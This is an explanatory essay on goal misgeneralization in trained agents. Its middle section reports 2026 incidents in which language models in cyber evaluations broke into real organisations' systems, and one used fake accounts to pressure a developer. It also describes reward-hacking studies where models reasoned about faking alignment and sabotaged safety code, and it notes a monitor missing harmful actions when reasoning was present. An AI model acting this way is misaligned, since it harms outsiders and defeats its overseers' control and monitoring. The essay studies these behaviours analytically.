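Two experiments come closer to changing the dynamics and measuring the goal. In the first, Langosco and colleagues let the CoinRun agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. They had trained the agent with PPO, which trains a policy together with a critic, a network that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, whether or not there was a coin. If the policy had been aiming for the same place, it should have stopped there or come back. In all 114 cases where it reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right.

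This change in the rules separated two proxies, reaching the wall and moving right, that ordinary levels could not separate. The test worked because the agent needed no new skill to go through a wall. Swapping the left and right controls would have been a harder test, because the agent's network had no memory and saw only one frame at a time, so it could not have noticed that its actions had new effects.

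In *Bad Habits*, Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) ran the second experiment in a T-shaped maze. A green or purple signal at the start indicated which of two goals at the far end the agent should visit. The agent earned 1 point for the right goal and lost 1 for the wrong one. In training, it learned to take one path after a green signal and another after a purple one. It could then choose the goal from its position alone and ignore the signal.

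The researchers then added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. Agents trained with PPO could no longer choose the correct goal, and their average score fell. DQN, which unlike PPO also learns from stored past experience, avoided the problem if it stored 100,000 steps, but not 10,000. PPO also coped with the ice if 20% of the agent's actions during training were replaced with random ones.

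The ice changed the dynamics, but the agent could still walk to either goal. Its behaviour is equally consistent with a proxy goal, such as visiting whichever goal lies at the end of the current path, and with a simple link between position and movement. Suau and colleagues report average scores, not how often the agents reached each goal, so some of the drop in score could also come from agents that got stuck.

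As of late 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that broadly changes the dynamics of an agent's environment, checks that the agent is still competent, and then makes it choose between the intended goal and a proxy.

### A goal or a learned habit

Suau and colleagues call what their agents learned a habit. The CoinRun agent may likewise have had only a habit of pressing right and jumping over things, and no goal.

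Psychologists test for this distinction in animals. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), experimenters class behaviour as goal-directed if the animal changes it when the action no longer leads to the same outcome, or when the animal no longer wants that outcome. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) describes a simulated agent that learned to repeat a rewarded action. When the action stopped bringing the reward, the agent gave it up more slowly the longer it had trained, as animals do.

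Changing the effects of actions can reveal more about how a learner represents its environment than changing the rewards. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that a learner may store where each state usually leads without modelling the individual steps. It can adapt quickly to new rewards, but not to new transitions between states. A learner with a full model can adapt to both. To tell the two apart, experimenters changed either the rewards or the transitions in a task and looked at which starting state human participants then chose.

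*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a similar test to define an agent: a system that would adapt its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse on ice steps left or right and slips the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the mouse instead slipped three quarters of the time, stepping left would give it the same chance. A mouse that learned the ice had changed and switched to stepping left would pass the test.

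A trained policy with fixed weights generally fails Kenton and colleagues' test for agency, because the policy stays the same when its actions have new effects. They therefore count the policy together with its training process as the agent. This fits the evolved circuits and robot arms, which needed further selection to adapt. OpenAI's robot hand is a partial exception, because its policy could adjust using its memory.

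Evidence from inside the networks gives more support for describing these agents as having goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, which had trained with the cheese in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. In about 5,000 mazes where the agent had to choose between the cheese and the corner, always guessing that it would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances in the maze was right 82.4% of the time, so the choice was partly systematic. The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even when the walking distance was the same.

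The researchers found 11 channels in the network whose activity tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced this activity with activity recorded in another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Changing just one of 32,768 activity values often sent the agent to a location the researchers had picked.

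A fixed sequence of movements could not be redirected in this way, so the agent must have been using a representation of where the cheese was. It used its skill at getting through the maze to head for whatever location that representation indicated. The control was only partial, and it became weaker for locations far from the route to the top right corner. Moving the real cheese also worked better than editing the network, which suggests that other parts of the network tracked the cheese too.

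Arghal and colleagues could likewise decode a rough map from their language model's internal activity, including the positions of the model and the goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. They argue that behaviour alone is not enough to attribute goals, because an agent may fail through lack of ability. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports evidence of internal planning in agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, although nobody had given them a model of the game. It does not establish whether agents in general learn to plan.

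The habit reading remains plausible for the agents on the ice, which had stopped using the signal that identified the correct goal. It is too simple for the maze agent, and so is the idea that this agent had a single wrong goal. The agent was drawn to both the cheese and the corner, and the layout of the maze helped determine which one it went to.

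## Language-model agents that met the real internet during a simulated exercise

In the coin and key games, researchers deliberately separated the intended outcome from the proxy. In 2026, a configuration error had a similar effect in a test of several language models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was measuring how well these language models could carry out cyberattacks in what it thought was a closed simulation. But the simulation was connected to the internet, and the models broke into the systems of real organisations.

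The models' commands worked on the real internet much as they would have in a good simulation, but they affected people outside the exercise. The models also kept their skill, so their behaviour is useful evidence about their goals.

### The exercise and the four models

*An Alignment Assessment of Recent Cybersecurity Incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four incidents, comprising seven runs. Each run was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve secret information, the flag. The models worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours without human involvement. Anthropic told them they were in a simulation with no internet access, but didn't tell them which systems were off limits. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the filters that normally block cyberattacks.

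| Model | State of the exercise | Response to the real systems | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Had not yet found the flag | Called the internet simulated, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and got into a security company's database | Time ran out while it was preparing another package |
| Internal research model | Target had shut down automatically | Tested whether the internet was real, decided it was a replica, and broke into an outside system | Recognised a real company and stopped |
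| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Had failed to find the flag on its target | Recognised a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, assumed it was part of the exercise, and took user data | In the run studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Had accidentally made its target unreachable | Treated outside systems as part of the exercise and took control of one | Used up its budget of text |

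Two of the models had therefore lost their target, and Opus 4.7 had taken about 1,800 actions on its target without success. The incidents involved two changes at once. The consequences became real, and the intended route to the flag was often blocked. Opus 4.6 tried to give up, but a fault disabled the command for ending the task. It tried to end the task seven more times during the run.

### From a mistaken belief to biased reasoning

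Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) covered the first three incidents and attributed them mainly to the set-up. It said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated, because the prompt had ruled out internet access. It cautiously noted that the newest of the three models was the one that stopped.

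By September, Anthropic had changed its explanation. It acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said. It now named two problems, biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify continuing) and recklessness (a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm).

The main evidence of bias is that Mythos 5 interpreted the same tool outputs differently outside the context of the incident. The researchers showed each tool output from the incident, on its own, to a separate instance of Mythos 5, and these instances judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's written reasoning clearly treated the output as a sign of a real system for only 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation for 72% and did not address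 the question for the rest.

The comparison is somewhat uneven because the separate instances were answering a direct question and had not read the prompt. That prompt ruled out internet access, which gave the original model a reason to doubt signs that the environment was real. But the prompt doesn't easily explain why the model's answers changed during the run. When the researchers paused the transcript at different points and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, Mythos 5 said they might in up to 88% of answers shortly after it settled on its plan, but almost never by the time it published the package.

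The internal research model showed a smaller bias. Separate instances read 66% of the evidence from its period of testing as real, compared with 31% in its original reasoning. Anthropic also used tools that interpret a network's internal activity, and these gave weak hints that Mythos 5 had unexpressed doubts. The tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

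### Reruns with edited evidence

To find out what the models' actions depended on, the researchers edited the transcripts and reran the models from points near the harmful decisions. In reruns longer than one step, another Claude model simulated the responses of the outside systems.

| Model | Edit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
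| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never published the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns |
| Opus 4.7 | Added evidence of a real, long-established business | It engaged with the company's system in 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | It engaged in 23% of reruns, almost always only to read data |
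| Opus 4.7 | Added a message from the operator forbidding access | It never engaged |
| Internal research model | Replaced the real company's name with a fictional one | It never stopped, compared with 5.5% of unedited reruns |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It always stopped |

The 5.5% figure weakens the encouraging reading from July. The internal research model stopped during the incident, but when the researchers reran it from the same point, it usually continued for at least ten more actions. A small chance of stopping at each point could still add up over a long run, so the original outcome may not have been a fluke.

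The timing of an instruction also mattered. Mythos 5 never stopped in these tests without a reminder of the exercise's limits. It stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when three of its own turns came after the reminder. Anthropic suspects that a model's recent activity gives it a kind of momentum, which may also affect how it interprets new evidence.

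The reruns began partway through a transcript, so the models sometimes continued from actions that were already harmful. The results are therefore better evidence of what makes a model stop acting harmfully than of how often it would take harmful actions in the first place.

### Investigations outside Anthropic

As of early December 2026, METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, does not appear to have published findings on the Claude incidents. Anthropic had signed an agreement with METR for an investigation, and Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers would be able to use Anthropic's internal systems. In October, METR published a related document, the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), but it is fairly brief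 and based only on the risk report, so it can't serve as an independent account of the incidents.

The best outside evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that had a similar incident in July during its own tests, which were deliberately connected to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended limits in 9 of 43 runs. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs with various models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project and used fake accounts to pressure the developer.

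In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) returned to the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit that code. In long tasks, a model periodically works from a summary of its work so far. The researchers inserted up to 16 statements into this summary indicating that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

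With about four additions, Mythos 5 said more often than not that the attack was out of bounds and would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. For some of them, this gap between their answers and their actions almost disappeared when they were asked only whether the developer was real.

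AISI's result is less encouraging than Anthropic's, in which a single clear statement about the target made Mythos 5 abandon its original route. One possible reason is that Anthropic put its statement in the latest output, whereas AISI put its additions in a summary of earlier work, where the momentum effect would make them less influential.

Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument that models gave when asked whether the developer was real. For example, Mythos 5 often treated signs that the developer used AI coding tools as evidence that the developer was a staged character, although many real developers use such tools. Every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the developer was simulated. If the errors were random, some would probably have supported the opposite conclusion, so this is good evidence of bias. The investigation was not fully independent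 of Anthropic's, because the two groups shared and discussed their findings.

### What simulated tests can show about real behaviour

A handful of incidents is too few to estimate how often a model would behave this way, so both groups built simulated versions. In Anthropic's capture-the-flag scenario, the model could solve the task only by going outside the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into an outside system, in 82% of runs. The rate was lower for its successors, at 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. But five other models, most of them older, ranged from 12% to 39%, so the results are stronger evidence that Mythos 5 was unusually bad than that models steadily improved.

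Besides cyberattacks, the problem appeared in simulated coding and data tasks that the models could not finish inside their permitted environment. Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 70%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Järviniemi and colleagues tested models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often the models tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved party. The rate was 60% for Mythos 5, 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's test found rates of about 30% for the successor models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, partly because it counted a wider range of actions. Its automated tester also tried to provoke misbehaviour, which probably produced higher rates than a fixed environment would.

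A model that recognises a simulation may do things it would not do in reality, which makes it look more dangerous than it is. In every run of Anthropic's scenario that included a severely harmful action, the model treated its surroundings, or the people in them, as fake. This was correct in the replication, though it had been a mistake in the original incidents.

A model may also recognise a test of its restraint and behave better than it otherwise would. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2% of AISI's runs, while Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often. AISI therefore can't tell whether the newer models are more restrained or just better at recognising the test. The digital organisms that stopped replicating in their test environment posed the same problem.

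More realistic simulations would reduce both distortions, but they are hard to build. AISI recommends treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even if the model outputs a claim that its surroundings are simulated, because models also output this claim when it is false. That seems right for detecting a problem, but a rate measured in a simulation still doesn't predict the rate in ordinary use, where impossible tasks and unclear limits may be much rarer.

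The models' explanations can also mislead monitoring software. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, but it flagged about 50% after the researchers removed the model's written reasoning.

### A kept task or a habit from exercises

The models kept their goal, judged by the practical test of whether a system finds new means to the same outcome. When the intended route failed, they found others and kept looking for the flag. Anthropic found no sign that they had a goal beyond the assigned task, coordinated with each other or tried to hide what they were doing.

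However, the designers also wanted the models to leave outsiders alone. In a sealed exercise, a policy that pursues the flag by any means earns the same score as one that pursues it only if doing so harms no outsiders. The two policies behave differently once the exercise has an open internet connection. This resembles goal misgeneralization in games, except that the models still pursued the assigned outcome and disregarded a limit on how to reach it.

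On one reading, the models had a task goal without enough restraint. Opus 4.7 is the most direct evidence for this, because it recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 also fits, since evidence that the situation was real changed what it said more than what it did. But the models did show some restraint. Opus 4.7 stopped when the operator forbade access, and the internal research model stopped whenever its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real.

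The researchers also reran the exercise from the point where the target shut down, telling the internal research model that it could end a broken exercise without penalty. It ended the exercise every time. A model determined to get the flag no matter what would have kept going. The lack of an approved way to stop may partly explain why this model persisted in the incident, and why Opus 4.6 did too.

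On the other reading, the models had learned a habit in exercises where nothing real was at stake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, and the company suggests that its models may lean towards assuming they are in one when unsure. In some training tasks, models justified guessing passwords or using a colleague's payment card by correctly noting that the website was fake. The same behaviour in a real environment would be harmful, even though the model had not changed.

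The habit reading explains the momentum effect and the one-sided arguments fairly well. It explains Opus 4.7's behavior poorly, because that model did not claim that the company was simulated. The two readings are compatible, since a model that habitually treated its surroundings as unreal would lose its reason for restraint but keep pursuing the task. A useful experiment would be to train otherwise identical models with and without exercises in which outsiders could suffer realistic harm, then compare them in an environment that neither had seen.

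### Evidence from changing the training

The incidents alone can't show that selection on outcomes caused the behaviour. Anthropic found no single root cause in its training. Milder forms of biased reasoning appeared in 3.4% of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0% late in training. If rewards had been steadily strengthening this behaviour, the rate would probably have risen. But Anthropic is unsure how closely the mild forms relate to the severe form in the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion helps them finish a task, but describe their evidence as relatively indirect.

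Experiments that vary training provide stronger evidence. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of models that learn to score well by cheating. They taught a model ways to cheat on programming tests, partly by training it on documents describing the cheats. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, where the cheats worked.

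After the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened in settings where cheating had not been an option. In about half of its answers to questions about its goals, it reasoned about pretending to be well-behaved. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on chat-style conversations made it behave well in chats, but problems remained when it worked as an agent. Similarly, AISI later found that models condemned an attack in their answers but carried it out in practice.

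In one version of the experiment, a line in the training prompt described cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour in other settings was 75–90% lower than without the line. Both versions rewarded the same cheats, so the model's behaviour elsewhere depended on the context in which it earned the reward as well as on the rewarded outcome.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) extends this work to a larger set of flawed tasks. It describes a model trained on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. It had misbehaved less before this training. In a simulated version of another company's security incident, the trained model attacked an outside platform in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did.

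This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can make a model more willing to cause harm in pursuit of a task. It doesn't show that the same thing happened to Mythos 5, because the researchers deliberately used a high concentration of the flawed environments that Anthropic normally tries to remove. Anthropic had still missed some. In February 2026, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview, an earlier model, after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in tasks that didn't mention one. It had learned to do this in other tasks, where the prompt did include a reviewer.

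Training can also reward a model for stopping. Anthropic built some exercises in which a legitimate obstacle made the task impossible and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. It left these out of the training for the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected that they made the model lazy, and now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, Anthropic took a version of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it with more of these exercises. Its average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most severe. The released Mythos 5 scored about 4.1. The comparison used only 12 simulated scenarios, and another model assigned the scores, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that rewarding a model for accepting failure can influence how it interprets evidence when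 continuing would cause harm.

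## Why success under one set of dynamics does not fix a goal under another

In a sealed exercise, a language model that would avoid harming outsiders can earn the same score as one that would not. The same problem arises in much simpler settings, where a short calculation shows how far a score narrows down a policy's possible goals and what further information would identify the actual one.

### Two levers and two rewards

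Suppose an agent pulls one of two levers. Lever A delivers food with probability 0.8 and lever B with probability 0.2. One reward function gives a reward of 1 for food and 0 otherwise. Another gives 0.8 for pulling A and 0.2 for pulling B, whether or not food arrives. Later, someone swaps the two probabilities.

| Reward function | Expected reward before the swap: A / B | Expected reward after the swap: A / B |
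|---|---|---|
| Pays for food | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.2 / 0.8 |
| Pays for pulling a lever | 0.8 / 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 |

Before the swap, every policy has the same expected score under both functions. For example, a policy that pulls lever A 70% of the time averages 0.62 under either one. Individual scores differ, because the first function returns 0 or 1 while the second always returns 0.8 for lever A, but that difference does not affect selection on average scores. Lever A has the higher expected score under both functions. After the swap, lever B has the higher expected score under the first function, while lever A still does under the second.

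### A theorem about changed dynamics

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The simplest obstacle is that a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal and so fits whatever the agent does (*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). The levers illustrate a less trivial one, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues call S′-redistribution (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2023). It moves reward between an action's possible next states without changing the action's average reward.

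Let R(s, a, s′) be the reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′, and let τ(s′|s, a) be the probability of arriving there. Then R₂ is a redistribution of R₁ under the dynamics τ if, for every state s and action a,

Σ_{s′} τ(s′|s, a) R₁(s, a, s′) = Σ_{s′} τ(s′|s, a) R₂(s, a, s′).

The reward for pulling levers is a redistribution of the reward for food. For lever A, the reward becomes 0.8 whether or not there is food, instead of 1 with food and 0 without.

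*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that if the new dynamics differ from the old ones for even one action in one state, some pair of reward functions will produce identical behaviour under the old dynamics but have different optimal policies under the new ones. The theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and at least two actions, where rewards may depend on the next state. It also requires that redistributing the reward leaves the agent's behaviour the same, which is true of optimal policies and of the two standard models of agents that choose better actions more often but not always.

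The proof assigns new rewards to the possible results of an action a in a state s, where the probabilities of those results differ between the old dynamics τ₁ and the new dynamics τ₂. The average of the new rewards must equal the old expected reward under τ₁ and some number x under τ₂. These two equations have a solution for any x, because two different probability distributions each add up to 1 and so can't be multiples of each other. The action is therefore optimal under the new dynamics if x is high enough and suboptimal if x is low enough, while behaviour under the old dynamics stays the same.

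For lever A, the equations are 0.8f + 0.2n = 0.8 and 0.2f + 0.8n = x, where f is the reward for food and n the reward for no food. Setting x = 2 gives f = 0.4 and n = 2.4. A reward function that gives six times as much for no food as for food therefore fits the agent's behaviour before the swap as well as the original does.

Skalse and Abate also measure how much the fitting reward functions can differ under the new dynamics. On their scale, 0 means that two functions rank all policies identically, and 1 is the distance between a reward function and its negative. The fitting functions span the whole scale, however similar the old and new dynamics are.

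In one example, an agent moves on a slippery grid. When it steps right, it lands on the square to its right, the square above that one or the square below it, each with probability 1/3. Two reward functions both give an average of 1 for stepping right, −1 for stepping left and 0 for stepping up or down. Without the slipping, one rewards moving right and the other rewards moving left. The second could, for instance, give −1 for landing directly to the right and 2 for landing on either diagonal, which averages to (−1 + 2 + 2)/3 = 1 when the grid is slippery.

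When the dynamics change only slightly, such a reversal requires extreme rewards. Suppose lever A's chance of delivering food falls from 0.8 to 0.79. A reward function that fits the old behaviour can still make A worth only 0.1 after the change, but it has to assign 14.8 to food and −55.2 to no food. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, lever A's expected reward can change by at most 0.01. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the set of possible rewards can avoid some of their negative results, provided the true reward is in the set. Limiting the size of rewards is a reasonable restriction for small changes in physics, but it does not prevent the reversal when the levers are swapped, because both original functions already assign rewards between 0 and 1.

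### Why a fixed policy shows so little

The theorem concerns which rewards fit the behaviour. Training produces a policy, and nothing in the theorem predicts which policy a learner will find.

A fixed policy also doesn't re-optimise when the dynamics change. If it always pulls lever A, it will keep doing so after the swap and get food only 20% of the time. An observer can't tell whether it aimed at food and failed to notice the change, aimed at pulling A, or had only a habit. The difference between the two rewards affects behaviour only if something adjusts to the new dynamics, such as further training, a planner, a memory that tracks the results of actions, or an outside search like the one that found new gaits for the damaged six-legged robot.

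Some of the rewards that fit are more plausible than others. Skalse and Abate's main results consider the worst case, but they also discuss learners with an inductive bias towards, say, simple reward functions. If the true reward is probably simple too, such a learner may come close to it. This bias would help rule out the reward that assigns a penalty of 55.2 to a missed meal. It would help much less with the levers, because "pull A" is at least as simple as "get food".

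### Rewards that depend only on the state

One way to exclude the reward for pulling levers is to assume that rewards depend only on the agent's state. Let food be worth f and its absence n, whichever lever the agent pulled. Lever A is the better choice before the swap only if 0.8f + 0.2n > 0.2f + 0.8n, which simplifies to f > n. Every reward function of this kind that favours A before the swap therefore favours B afterwards.

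Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) argue more generally, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that if the true reward depends only on the state, any state-only reward that explains the optimal behaviour under one set of dynamics also gives the right behaviour under every other. Their argument requires chains of links to connect all states, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. They also argue the converse, that only state-only rewards can transfer to all possible dynamics.

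The first result needs an extra condition when chance influences the next state. If both levers gave food half the time, the states could still be linked, but the agent would have no reason to prefer either lever, so we could not infer from its choices how much it valued food. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives more general conditions for rewards that do not depend on the action.

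Fu and colleagues tested the idea with an algorithm that infers a reward from an expert's behaviour. They then changed the environment and trained a new policy on the inferred reward. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the algorithm recovered the true reward when the inferred reward could depend only on the state, and the new policy behaved optimally under new random dynamics. When the inferred reward could also depend on the action, the new policy did only slightly better than random. In a maze, the researchers moved a wall so that the agent had to go round the right side instead of the left to reach the goal. The new policy reached the goal consistently only when it was trained on a state-only reward. Rewards that also depended on the action encouraged the agent to take the old, blocked path.

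The hardest test used a simulated four-legged "ant" that had learned to run. The researchers disabled and shrank two of its legs. A policy copied from the intact ant's behaviour scored −58.8 and did not move forward. A new policy trained on the inferred state-only reward scored 130.3, with the ant turning to face forwards and crawling on its two remaining legs. Training on the true reward gave 315.5, so the inferred reward preserved the general aim but led to much lower performance.

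The copied policy, the closest counterpart to an evolved controller with fixed weights, failed. The inferred reward helped because the researchers used it for a new round of training. Their algorithm also restricted the reward to depend only on the state, whereas ordinary selection on outcomes does not restrict a policy's goal in this way.

A state-only reward can also be the wrong one. In CoinRun, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level are both facts about the agent's state, and they coincided throughout training. States with the coin elsewhere never occurred, so no chain of links connected them to the training levels. Restricting the reward to states can separate an outcome from the action that usually produces it, but not from another outcome that always occurs with it.

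### Behaviour under several sets of dynamics

Cao and colleagues calculate how much of a reward function remains undetermined when the policy is known in only one environment. With n states and k actions, a reward function that depends on state and action consists of nk numbers. A policy provides only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining n numbers, one for each state, can take any value.

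Behaviour in a second environment can supply the missing information. Cao and colleagues prove that two agents with the same reward function reveal it, up to an added constant, if their environments differ enough. They assume that the agents earn a bonus for keeping their choices varied, which leads them to choose each action with probability

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ).

Here Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) is the value of the state, and λ controls how random the choices are.

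Suppose λ is 0.2 in the lever example, treated as a single choice. The levers differ in value by 0.6, so before the swap the agent pulls A about 95% of the time under either reward. After the swap, an agent rewarded for food pulls A about 5% of the time, and one rewarded for pulling levers still pulls it about 95% of the time. An agent whose reward was an equal mixture of the two would pull each lever half the time. We can therefore infer from the frequencies how strongly each reward influences the agent. We could infer less from a strictly optimal agent, because it would always pull the better lever, however small the difference.

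The swap does not determine the entire reward function. In Cao and colleagues' setting, food has to count as a state the agent enters, and the reward has to be attached to that state. If the agent returns to the levers after each result, the two sets of choices determine how it values food compared with no food, and one lever compared with the other. But part of the reward could move from the moment of choice to the moment after it, if it moved equally for both results. The agent would receive that part whatever it did, so it wouldn't affect the agent's choices. Determining that part would require an environment where the agent's choices affect how often it gets a result, such as one where lever A sometimes jams and the agent has to pull again.

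*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an experimenter who chooses the environments, for example by rearranging a maze. If any environment is allowed, a few are enough to remove all the ambiguity about the agent's reward that experiments can remove. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition under which two environments suffice. It also proves a negative result about variables that the agent's actions don't affect. For example, if a lamp lights up at random whichever lever the agent pulls, swapping the levers reveals nothing about how much the agent values the light.

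These results assume that the agent behaves optimally in each environment, so it must have adapted to each one. Another difficulty is that a single policy trained under both sets of dynamics may not be able to detect which set is in effect. If each is equally likely, always pulling A yields food half the time, and so does always pulling B.

A policy with a memory can do better by staying with a lever that has just given food and switching otherwise. After the first pull, it chooses the better lever 80% of the time, so it gets food with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Selection would favour this policy over one that always pulls A, and it would keep getting food after later swaps without further training. The robot hand's policy similarly used its memory to adapt to physics it could not observe directly.

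Like the cheese appearing outside its corner, the swap has to occur often enough in training to affect selection, unless the training method searches for such rare cases, as minimax regret training does.

Even the flexible policy might be aiming at something other than food. Suppose the dispenser clicks whenever food drops. Under both sets of dynamics, staying with the lever that just clicked earns exactly the same score as staying with the lever that just gave food. Swapping the dynamics can't separate the click from the food, because it changes how the levers work but not the dispenser.

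### Why a causal model secures skill and not the intended goal

If a policy does well under a very wide range of changes, it must have learned a great deal about its environment. Richens and Everitt (2024) make this precise in *Robust agents learn causal world models*. A causal model describes which variables influence which others and with what probabilities, so it can predict the effect of changing one of them. Richens and Everitt consider changes to a variable that don't depend on the other variables, such as fixing its value, shifting it by a set amount or reversing it, as well as random mixtures of such changes.

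They prove that, in almost all environments, an agent's optimal choices under all these changes contain enough information to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects its utility (the quantity its choices are meant to maximise). The exceptions are finely balanced cases in which some variable happens not to affect the expected utility. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is approximate. For small shortfalls, the error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and weak causal connections may go undetected.

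The proof uses the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent bets on whether a lamp is on, and wins 1 if it is right. The experimenter announces that the lamp will be forced off with probability q, and gradually raises q. If the lamp would otherwise be on with probability p, it is now on with probability (1 − q)p, and the agent should change its bet when this falls to one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, then p = 0.8. With several variables, both the probabilities and the direction of influence can be worked out from many such switching points.

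The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and it is told which change has occurred. The second condition doesn't rule out agents that cope without being told, since they could also cope if told. A more serious limit is that the agent's decision must not affect its utility by changing the environment. The theorem therefore covers a bet on a lamp or a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk, but not levers that deliver food or robots that move objects. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to these cases, because the assumption mainly simplifies their proofs.

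They also prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find the best policy for any utility that depends on the environment's variables. They suggest that this could explain how training on a narrow objective produces general competence. But because the same model serves any of these utilities, having it doesn't ensure that a policy pursues the intended goal. A model of the levers, the dispenser and the click is equally useful for getting food, hearing clicks and avoiding food.

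The theorem takes the utility as given. An agent that keeps getting food under every possible change, including changes that silence the dispenser or make it click when empty, has kept the goal of getting food by any behavioural test. But the theorem assumes this success and implies only that the agent has a causal model. An agent that pursued clicks just as reliably would also need one. Finding a causal model in a trained policy would therefore be good evidence that its skill will survive new dynamics, but would not show what it will use the skill for.

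### Whether lessons from evolution apply to gradient training

The ambiguity about rewards is the same for evolutionary algorithms and for gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights in the direction that improves its score. Redistributing the reward does not change the expected score J(π) of any policy, so it changes neither the ranking that evolution estimates nor the slope that gradient training follows. In practice, both methods use a limited number of trials, and a reward of 0 or 1 gives noisier estimates than a steady 0.8. This noise can affect which policy a particular run finds, but it does not identify which reward the designer intended.

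Selection and gradient training can find different solutions, because only gradient training calculates which changes to the weights should help. Researchers therefore disagree about how much they can infer about trained AI systems from the history of natural selection.

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that human evolution is a serious warning. Natural selection favoured people's ancestors for one simple outcome, the spread of their genes, yet people do not generally pursue that outcome, and many use contraception, for example. In Yudkowsky's view, this shows that even intense optimisation for an exact criterion need not produce a mind that aims at it.

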